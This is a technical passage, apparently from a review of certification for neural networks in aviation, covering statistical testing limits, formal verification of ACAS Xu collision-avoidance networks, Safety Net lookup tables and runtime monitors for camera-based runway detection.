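In the 3/*n* rule, *n* is the number of independent trials. An approach from three nautical miles at 140 knots lasts about 77 seconds, and a camera taking 30 frames per second records about 2,300 images in that time. A hundred approaches give 230,000 images, and if the detector finds the runway in all of them, the rule seems to show that the failure rate is at most 1.3 in 100,000 images.

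But the images from one approach show the same runway in the same weather. If worn markings cause a detector error in one frame, they will probably cause one in the next. If all the frames of an approach succeed or fail together, the team has only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 3 per cent of approaches.

Real data lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

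*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same approach. With ρ = 0.1, the 230,000 images are worth about 1,000 independent ones, and even with ρ = 0.01 they are worth only about 9,600. The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures at all. In that case developers also have no failures from which to estimate ρ, and counting approaches is safer. Approaches to the same runway on the same day are not fully independent either.

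Similar frames also cause problems when developers split their data. EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points, so a random split can meet this requirement even though it tests the network on near-copies of its training images. EASA says more critical applications should have stricter independence requirements. Requiring a split by runway would be one example, because the test would then measure how the detector performs at runways that were not in its training data.

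### Other ways a test result can mislead

Even independent trials give a failure rate only for the mix of conditions tested. Suppose a runway detector fails in 20 per cent of approaches into a low sun and in 0.1 per cent of all others. If low-sun approaches make up 1 per cent of the test but 10 per cent of flights, the failure rate will be about 0.3 per cent in the test and 2.1 per cent in service. A larger test with the same mix would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

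Reusing a test set is a subtler problem. If 100 candidate networks each fail on 0.3 per cent of inputs, any one of them has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 1,000-image test without a failure. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4 per cent. A team that tries all 100 and submits one that passes would claim 95 per cent confidence by the 3/*n* rule, even though it was almost certain to find such a network.

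To correct for this when there are *k* candidates, the limit for one with no failures becomes ln(*k*/0.05)/*n*, which for 100 candidates is 7.6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The correction is valid only if the team fixed the candidates before seeing any results. In practice, developers look at the failures, change the data or the settings and train again, so information from the test set leaks into the next model. EASA warns that such an iteration may invalidate the test set and require a new one, which for camera-based perception can mean more flights. An assessor would also need to know how often the team had used the test set, and the final score doesn't show this.

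Wrong labels also limit what testing can show. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect detector will appear to fail once in 1,000 images. A detector that has learned a mistake the labellers often make will be scored as correct when it repeats that mistake. People can re-examine every case where the network and the label disagree, but they won't find the cases where both are wrong in the same way. Collision avoidance largely avoids this problem because the correct answers come from the table.

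### What MLEAP found

MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, aimed to find out for EASA which of the available methods work in practice. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on three example systems. The first transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10 per cent wrong words despite noise and varied accents. The second finds lightning damage and dents in images of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. The third is ACAS Xu, where the network has to reproduce the lookup tables. The team usually tried a method on small or familiar datasets before applying it to the aviation ones.

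The project team selected several published generalisation bounds and calculated them for small networks, then for the aviation systems. Results varied by architecture. Some bounds gave precise limits on the generalisation gap for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The team also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so relying on them would lead to choosing the wrong model. EASA had expected the project to help refine its guidance on LM-04. Applicants can use some of these bounds for networks like those in collision avoidance, but not for the deep networks that process images or speech.

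The findings on data were similar. The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, drew on more than 80 references and tested the methods that seemed applicable. No method isolated even a subset of those factors, and Galibert and colleagues call the information from all of them "fuzzy". The experiments on numerical representations of speech produced nothing helpful. For ACAS Xu, the team tried two ways of offsetting the unbalanced training data, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

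They compared statistical tests, mathematical proof and trials judged by experts as ways of assessing robustness. They found statistical tests suitable for most of the properties they considered, but sampling cannot cover every possible input when the input space has many dimensions. Proofs give stronger results, but usually only for small neighbourhoods around individual inputs. Field trials and expert judgement give less confidence, and the team would consider them for low-criticality applications. They recommend combining the methods. This is sensible, but a combination does not by itself produce a failure rate.

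The project's performance targets also show how far ordinary machine-learning practice is from the failure rates used in aviation. About 60 failure-free trials can support a claim of 95 per cent accuracy, whereas a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour requires 300,000 failure-free hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since the damage detector assists a human inspector and does not fly the aircraft. But Galibert and colleagues ask what 95 per cent accuracy means and how the remaining 5 per cent of errors are distributed. The average would give an airline little reassurance if most of those errors were missed lightning strikes.

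### Certificates based on sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a procedure, modelled on aviation, for turning test results into a formal certificate for high-risk AI in general. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate what Levy and Perl call a "definitive, auditable upper bound on the system's true failure rate". The tools need no access to the network's internals, and Levy and Perl say that they work for any architecture.

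RoMA takes one input and creates many versions of it with random disturbances within the permitted range. For each version, it records the highest confidence that the network assigns to any wrong answer. It then tests whether these values follow a normal distribution, and if they don't, it transforms them and tests again. It uses the normal curve to calculate how often this confidence would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

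The normal curve lets RoMA estimate probabilities much smaller than counting failures could. On that curve, a value with a 10⁻⁹ chance of being exceeded lies six standard deviations from the mean, whereas a sample of 1,000 values rarely extends much beyond three. The normality test can therefore confirm the curve's shape only where there are data, but the estimate depends on its shape far outside them. Confidence values also lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot be exactly normal.

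Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method depends on normality, and that it could certify an unsafe system if sampling misses a narrow region of dangerous inputs. When the confidence values fail the normality test, one of their remedies is to redefine the disturbances until the values pass. That may be reasonable for a language model, where they suggest replacing random typing errors with changes of wording. It is harder to justify in aviation, because aircraft will meet glare whether or not the resulting confidence values are normal.

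The best evidence for RoMA is a comparison on ACAS Xu networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for another method to calculate the failure probability exactly. RoMA came within 1 per cent of the exact values in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. If this means one percentage point, as it does in the paper's example with language models, RoMA is accurate enough to be useful for failure rates of several per cent, but its error is ten million times larger than a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

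The Hoeffding margin causes a bigger difficulty. Levy and Perl use 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence as their example and note that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. To bring the margin down to 10⁻⁹, a developer needs

*n* = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs.

Testing that many images at a million per second would take about 73,000 years. The elementary bound, which counts trials without a failure, would require 4.6 billion trials, so the proposed bound is far less efficient for this purpose.

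gRoMA also considers only inputs that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance. A detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty under ideal conditions could still get an excellent score, provided that small disturbances did not affect the other nineteen. So the result measures how stable the correct answers are, and the overall failure rate must include the original errors as well. The case study, an automatic braking system for cars, does not resolve these points. It sets a target of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and describes the steps, but it reports no sample size and no measured failure rate, and it does not explain how a probability per disturbed image becomes a rate per hour.

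### What better sampling can add

Stratified testing divides the ODD into groups of conditions, such as night approaches in rain, and tests each group separately. If group *h* accounts for a share *w*ₕ of operations and has failure rate *p*ₕ, the overall rate is Σ *w*ₕ*p*ₕ. This weighting corrects for a test mix that differs from operations, as long as the shares are known, and the separate results reveal groups with high failure rates that an average would hide. For a condition that occurs in 1 per cent of approaches, 3,000 targeted trials provide about as much evidence on that condition as a random sample of 300,000 approaches, which would include it about 3,000 times.

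Dividing the tests among groups does not reduce the number needed to support a claim about the overall failure rate, though. If none of the *n* tests fails, the upper limit on that rate is at least 3/*n* however the tests are divided, because all the remaining failures could be in the group with the fewest tests relative to its share of operations.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. A hundred computers, each simulating collision-avoidance encounters at a thousand times real speed, can cover 3 × 10⁷ hours in under two weeks. The resulting limit on the error rate applies only to the simulated world. If engineers are only 99 per cent sure that the simulator includes every condition that matters, more runs will not make them surer, and this doubt soon outweighs the statistical uncertainty.

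Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs by concentrating on dangerous cases. In importance sampling, the simulator produces difficult encounters more often than they really occur, and the analysis gives each one a correspondingly smaller weight. To estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to within about 10 per cent, ordinary sampling needs around a billion runs. If a tenth of the difficult encounters end in failure, and each has the same weight of one in a million, about 900 runs are enough. Real cases are more complicated, but importance sampling can still greatly reduce the number of runs.

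Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For collision avoidance, the simulation might first estimate how often two aircraft come within 4,000 feet, then how often those pairs come within 2,000 feet, and so on down to a collision. If there are seven stages and each has a probability of one in ten, the probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁷, and each stage needs only a moderate number of runs. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

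Both methods need a trustworthy probability for each kind of encounter, including rare ones, and a way to tell which cases are close to failure. If the search misses a second, isolated group of failures, the estimate will be too low and the result won't show it. Collision avoidance suits these methods because the distance between the aircraft measures how close they are to colliding, and recorded traffic can supply the probabilities. For a runway detector, engineers can vary the sun, haze and position in a simulator and watch the error in the runway outline grow. But nobody has a probability distribution over all real camera images, and an unfamiliar pattern of rubber marks may make the detector fail suddenly, without near misses for the search to follow.

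## What can be proved about a neural network, and for which functions?

Tests check a network only at individual inputs, so they can miss a dangerous input that lies between them. Formal verification covers every input in a region. The developer states a property, which is a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, gives an example from collision avoidance in which the network should not issue an alert if the intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft. "Distant" and "much slower" become ranges for the network's inputs, and "no alert" becomes a comparison between its output scores.

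A verification tool then searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. It finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. Researchers call a tool sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no test set can do, but it applies only to the inputs and the condition that the developer specified.

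### A proof for two neurons

Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

*n*₁ = max(0, *x*), *n*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 1), *y* = *n*₁ − *n*₂.

Engineers call the function max(0, *z*) a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 0.6.

The quickest method calculates a range for each neuron. Both *n*₁ and *n*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same *x*. The first neuron reaches 1 only at *x* = 1, where the second also equals 1 and cancels it.

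Linear bounds keep track of this dependence. Within the permitted range, *n*₁ never lies above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and *n*₂ never lies below the line (2*x* − 1)/4. Therefore

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − (2*x* − 1)/4 = 0.75,

which is closer but still not enough. The tool now splits the problem at the point where the first neuron switches on. If *x* ≤ 0, then *n*₁ is 0 and *y* cannot be positive. If *x* ≥ 0, then *n*₁ equals *x* exactly, and with the line (2*x* − 1)/2 as the lower bound for *n*₂ we get *y* ≤ 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. Had the developer asked for *y* ≤ 0.4, the tool could have returned *x* = 0.5 as a counterexample. This combination of bounding and splitting is known as branch and bound.

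Reachability methods calculate the set of all possible outputs instead. In the example, the values that enter the two neurons, *x* and 2*x* − 1, trace a straight line as *x* goes from −1 to 1. The ReLUs bend this line into three pieces. The output *y* stays at 0 while both neurons are off, rises to 0.5 while only the first is on, and falls back to 0 once both are on. The reachable outputs are therefore exactly the numbers from 0 to 0.5, which proves the property. With more inputs, the pieces are many-sided shapes instead of lines. Some tools store each piece as a star set, which consists of a centre, a list of direction vectors and linear limits on how far the set extends along them. A weighted sum changes only the centre and the vectors, while a ReLU whose input can have either sign splits the star set in two.

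Those cuts are the main reason verification takes so much computation. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) notes that standard linear programming can easily handle everything in such a network except the activation functions. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. Most of these combinations are impossible (in the example, *n*₂ can never be on while *n*₁ is off), but the tool has to rule them out.

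### Reluplex and the ten properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools. The solver looks for values that satisfy the network's equations but violate the property being checked. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as solving the weighted sums first and dealing with the ReLUs only when it has to.

It can do this because it temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent. In the small example, it might look for a *y* above 0.6 by starting with *x* = 0, *n*₁ = 0.7 and *n*₂ = 0. This satisfies the equation for *y* but not the first ReLU, since max(0, 0) is not 0.7. Raising *x* to 0.7 repairs the first neuron but switches the second one on, and *y* drops to 0.3. If such repairs keep undoing each other, the solver splits a neuron into its on and off cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes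 that many neurons never need splitting, which makes the method efficient in practice.

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (distance, two angles and two speeds) and 300 neurons in six layers. The team wrote ten properties to check. The usual benchmark applies four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. In the original experiments, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

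Current tools prove 139 of the 186 cases and find counterexamples in the other 47, so the ten safety properties do not hold for every network, although later papers often summarise the work as a proof of them. Even if the properties held for every network, they would leave most of the policy unchecked, because they cover only selected encounters and do not fully specify collision avoidance.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

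The ten properties concern the network's output at a single instant, but the crew needs a series of advisories to keep the aircraft apart. Genin and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties. Closed-loop verification includes how the aircraft move between decisions.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) used two star-set tools, NNV and nnenum, to check whether the aircraft in ten encounters could come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Each tool starts with a region of possible positions, for example 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. It moves the whole region forward by two seconds of flight, passes it through the network and finds every advisory that could result. If the region could produce two different advisories,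 the tool has to follow both, and each may select a different network for the next step.

Both tools proved all ten encounters safe. In seven of them the intruder approaches from the side, a case in which an earlier interval-based method had verified only 75 per cent of the area. But the study used only 5 of the 45 networks, those for aircraft already at the same altitude. Both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the network received their true positions rather than sensor estimates. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the ten cases are not meant to cover the state space. Christensen and colleagues conclude from the comparison that no existing tool is both complete and able to scale.

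An approach that takes less work starts with a proof about the controller's task. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse proofs from control theory, which can show that any controller is safe for an unlimited time if it stays within a certain envelope of actions. They then verify that the network stays inside that envelope. This method doesn't require following an encounter step by step or having a table of right answers. It does need equations for how the aircraft move, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those equations.

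### What the tools can do in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound, as in the two-neuron example, and run on graphics processors. Verifying selected properties is no longer a serious computational problem for networks of this size.

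It is less clear how far one can trust the answers. A tool that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input. A tool that reports a proof does not have to supply the proof, and it gets full marks unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, reported 123. ACT may have been better at these problems, but the people who proposed the set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound tools.

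In the main track, the organisers marked at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, partly because of a late programming error, and α,β-CROWN had one. The current version of nnenum, one of the two tools in the closed-loop study, had 58, including one on ACAS Xu. Vibecheck, which came second overall, is largely the work of an AI coding assistant over two months. Even when a verification method is correct, errors in the program that implements it can make its proofs unreliable. Ladner and colleagues give a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that can be checked separately.

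Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but the processors that run neural networks round their results. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail in the running program, so developers cannot assume that a proof for the trained model also holds on the aircraft's computer.

When a property fails for some inputs, it helps to know how likely those inputs are. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation and tests the method on one of the ten ACAS Xu properties. These bounds are closer to what a safety assessment needs than a yes-or-no answer, but like the rare-event methods, they require a trustworthy probability distribution over encounters.

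### A network with a list of its mistakes

For HCAS and VCAS, developers can check much more than a few properties, because the table gives the right advisory at every grid point and they can compare the networks with it. Christensen and colleagues used this comparison to build what they call a Safety Net, which combines the networks with a separate lookup table. This second table holds the right advisory for every grid point where a network gives the wrong one, and the system consults it before the networks.

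VCAS chooses between advisories such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". It has one network for each of the nine possible previous advisories, which leaves four inputs per network.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the lookup tables (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
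| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit into the 512 MB of a current flight management computer. The VCAS lookup tables are large partly because each entry takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a plainer format with 17 bytes per entry would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB. In their comparison of network designs, VCAS networks typically left far fewer points wrong than HCAS networks did, yet the final VCAS average is six times worse. A few poor networks among the nine would explain this.

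A Safety Net remains correct even if its networks are poorly trained, because its lookup table corrects all their errors, though the table then has to be longer.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, had built a similar system for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, but they checked the boxes between neighbouring grid points instead of the points themselves. For each box, a verification tool has to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it is one that the table gives at some corner. They first ran DeepPoly, which quickly calculates approximate bounds, and then used Reluplex and another solver on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. They put the boxes that remained unproved into the safety net.

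Unlike the newer version, this one covers the states between the grid points. But its condition is loose at the borders between advisories. If the advisory is "strong left" at one corner of a box and "clear of conflict" at another, the network may give either one anywhere in the box. This affects the 13 per cent of boxes whose corners have different advisories, and these boxes determine the exact timing of an advisory.

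Proving a property over a box of inputs also takes far more computation than running the network at single points. Damour and colleagues fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft at the same altitude, which left 304,000 boxes, and the solvers needed two to three days. With the speeds free, there would be about 37 billion boxes, which would take more than 600 years at the same pace, although today's tools are much faster. They justified the fixed speeds by saying that they are the worst case most of the time, which is an argument from experience and not part of the proof.

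### What the check of every grid point leaves out

Christensen and colleagues tested their system at every grid point and left the space between the points to future work, so their statement that it was "tested on every possible scenario" is true only of the grid points. Their case for Objective LM-04 has the same limit.

The HCAS grid has wide gaps, with no distance values between 5,000 and 7,000 feet and angles 9 degrees apart. For an intruder 6,000 feet away, rounding to the grid can change the distance by 1,000 feet and shift the intruder's position sideways by about 470 feet. A near mid-air collision means less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, so the rounding error can exceed the separation the system has to protect. A poor advisory may not last long, since the advisory is renewed every second, but the comparison at the grid points cannot establish this. The VCAS grid is much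 finer near the critical altitudes, with steps of 25 feet.

The right advisory between grid points is not obvious. Christensen and colleagues say that the original systems interpolate, taking a weighted average of the surrounding points' scores, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that ACAS Xu uses the nearest point. These rules can give different advisories. Suppose that at 4,000 feet a left turn scores 10 and "clear of conflict" scores 0, while at 5,000 feet they score 4 and 5. At 4,700 feet, interpolation gives 5.8 for the turn and 3.5 for "clear of conflict", so the system orders a turn. Using the nearest point, 5,000 feet, gives "clear of conflict". The Safety Nets cannot interpolate because Christensen and colleagues trained the networks to reproduce only the winning advisory, which made them more accurate at the grid points but discarded the scores that interpolation needs.

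Agreement with the table also does not show that the table is right. The table is calculated from assumptions about how aircraft move, how intruders behave, how pilots respond and how many needless alerts are acceptable in return for fewer collisions. An error in any of these passes into the table, and the Safety Net then reproduces it exactly. This objection is weaker for the real ACAS Xu, because its tables are part of a published standard and developers can treat them as the requirement. The HCAS and VCAS tables have no such status. Someone still has to show by simulation, flight trials or closed-loop proofs that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart.

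Finally, the real systems are much larger than HCAS. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so they close at no more than 400 feet per second, whereas the standard allows about 2,025. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid of similar fineness over the full range would have about 1.2 × 10⁹ states per network for ACAS Xu and 1.3 × 10⁸ for ACAS Xa. Running the networks at that many points is feasible, but storing the errors may not be. If the ACAS Xu networks were wrong as often as those of HCAS, at 0.35 per cent of points, and each entry took 21 bytes, 40 networks would need lookup tables totalling about 3.5 GB, seven times the capacity of the flight management computer.

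A coarser grid would solve the memory problem. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues put the original ACAS Xu tables at 120 million points in total, and for a grid of that size the same calculation gives only about 9 MB of corrections. But the points would be farther apart, so the check would be complete over a grid that represents the encounters less well. Nobody has yet built a Safety Net for the full standards, and the error rate on such a grid is unknown. Christensen and colleagues describe their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of size for a certified system.

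### No table for a runway

A runway detector has no table of right answers, so it cannot have a Safety Net. Verification tools can work without a table, but only if someone specifies a property to check. Nobody can define in terms of pixels which images show a runway or where the outline belongs in each one.

Researchers therefore usually prove a substitute called local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that the class stays the same however the pixel values change within a small range. The original image's label serves as the specification for all the altered images.

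Each of these neighbourhoods covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 possible values per pixel, if each neighbourhood allows every pixel value to change by at most 2, covering all possible images would take more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ neighbourhoods. Most of these images are random noise that no camera would record, but excluding them from the proof would require defining which images a camera can record.

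In one competition problem, tools have to prove that the MetaRoom networks, which recognise indoor objects, give the same answer while the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. An aircraft on approach at 140 knots moves 2.4 metres between two frames of a camera taking 30 per second, about 120,000 times the width of the range of positions each proof covers.

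Network size is not the main obstacle, since the same tool proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, including some properties that let every pixel change. Larger disturbances make a property harder to prove, because more neurons can switch on or off and the property is more likely to be false. For binary networks that read traffic signs, with pixel changes of 1 to 15 steps out of 255, no tool proved any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

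Developers can train networks so that proofs succeed. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained with recent methods of this kind. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes.

| Images | Permitted change per pixel value | Right on the original image | Right, with a proof for the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
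| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

A change of 8 steps out of 255 in pixel values is barely visible, yet the networks trained to withstand it get more than four in ten of the original images wrong. Glare, haze or a wet runway changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8 steps, and these changes are correlated across pixels. Local robustness is still useful evidence that a network can tolerate sensor noise and small calibration errors. It is not evidence that the network will work on a new runway, and if the network is wrong about an image, a proof of robustness would only show that it is wrong about the neighbouring images too.

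One way to prove something about larger changes in a scene is to verify a network together with a second network that generates its input images. Another competition problem does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The second network generates each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that stand for variation in the surroundings. Together the two networks form a single function with four inputs, about as many as VCAS has. Nine tools answered all 60 questions about it, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs hold for every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges. They do not show whether a real camera would record those images or whether it would record others, which is again a question about data.

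## Can a monitor detect in flight that the component should not be trusted?

Tests and proofs take place before the aircraft flies, and for camera-based perception they leave most inputs unexamined. Developers can add a runtime monitor, an on-board function that checks during operation whether the aircraft may use the learned component's output. When the monitor rejects the output, the aircraft falls back on a simpler function, a procedure or the crew.

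Under Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, developers should design the system to check in flight that its inputs lie within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution, and that its outputs stay within set limits of performance and confidence. If the other evidence leaves too much risk, they must add another layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches the component off and a conventional system that replaces it.

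A monitor cannot check the component's output against the right answer, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. The Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS are an exception, but only at the grid points.

### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the ODD, so it needs a limit and a sensor for each parameter. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested one at DLR on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched the camera image for people, represented by mannequins, on the landing pad. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The monitor also checked that the drone stayed inside a permitted area, where the background was mostly plain concrete.

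The team labelled 587 images from the flights by hand. Across all of them, the network found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. For images inside the ODD, those figures rose to 87 and 96 per cent. The size of the improvement depends on the flight plan, since six of the twelve flights deliberately broke the ODD's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The network still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins inside the ODD, and a monitor of this kind cannot detect those errors because every condition it checks was within limits.

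Work at DLR by Torens, Gupta and colleagues automated the step from the ODD to the monitor. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* describes a tool in which an engineer enters the ODD as a tree of parameters with limits. A translator then turns each limit into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams. They ran the resulting monitors on recorded drone flights and on simulated flights in which a network looked for other aircraft. Automatic translation avoids copying errors, but a monitor can check only what a sensor can measure. For a camera that finds runways, the aircraft's position and attitude are easy to check, but checking for glare on a wet runway or worn markings would need a sensor that recognises them.

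For HCAS, the monitor would only have to check the network's own inputs. It would still miss every grid point where the networks are wrong, because all those points lie inside the permitted ranges.

### Measuring how unusual an input looks

A monitor can also score how far an input lies from the training data. Engineers call inputs from a different distribution out-of-distribution. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

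*d*(*x*) = √[(φ(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ)].

Here φ(*x*) is a list of numbers that describes the image *x*. It may contain simple properties such as brightness, or the values in one of the network's later layers, which researchers call its feature space. The vector μ is the average of this list over the training images, and the matrix Σ records how much the numbers vary, individually and together.

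If two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, with a correlation of 0.9, an image where both equal 2 has a distance of about 2.1. The distance rises to about 8.9 if one equals 2 and the other −2, because the features usually rise and fall together. A monitor that checked each feature separately would treat the two images alike.

The score needs representative training data and a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off lets fewer unfamiliar images through but rejects more images overall, which makes the component less available.

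In the drone study, the team described each image by brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. To imitate a camera fault, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight. The first three properties hardly changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights, so any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.1 would have separated the two sets. This is strong evidence that the edge value can detect one severe fault that affects the whole image, but a small patch of glare may barely change any of the four values.

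A more basic limitation is that the score measures how closely an image resembles the training data, which only roughly indicates whether the network is right. The network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about a familiar-looking one.

### Three monitors on runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares three monitors on a small runway detector. The detector's 2,212 synthetic test images show 79 runways that were not in its training data. The researchers counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or reported a second runway. By this fairly strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

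One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. Another separately checked each of the four image properties used in the drone study. The third examined values inside the network, just before its output. Before the test, the researchers had recorded these values for correct detections and enclosed them in a set of boxes. The monitor rejected any image whose values fell outside the boxes. The published results imply the following rates.

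| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal rates in the first two columns, and two of the monitors come close to that. The comparison slightly understates the position check's performance, because some of the "right" images lay outside the ODD and the monitor was supposed to reject them. With all three monitors, wrong images that get through fall from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of the total, but mostly because the monitors reject 41 per cent of all images. The detector output that gets through is only slightly more reliable than before. The researchers conclude that availability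 is too low for safety-critical use.

They also added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. With moderate out-of-focus blur, the image-property monitor rejected every image, including the 58 per cent that the detector still got right. It caught fewer than one in six of the images that the detector got wrong when the blur was moderate and resembled frosted glass. Its success depended on whether the disturbance changed one of the four properties it checks.

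The monitor inside the network did worst under heavy noise. The detector was wrong on 82 per cent of the heavily noisy images, and the monitor rejected only 6 per cent of these wrong results, but 46 per cent of the correct ones. The monitor relied on the network's internal values, which the noise disturbed.

### Comparing the answer with other information

A wrong output may contradict information the aircraft has from another source. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that uses the known shape of the runway. A network estimates where the four runway corners lie in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. Other software calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit these estimates, works out where the corners should appear from there, and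 measures how much the estimates differ from that result. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to find faulty signals.

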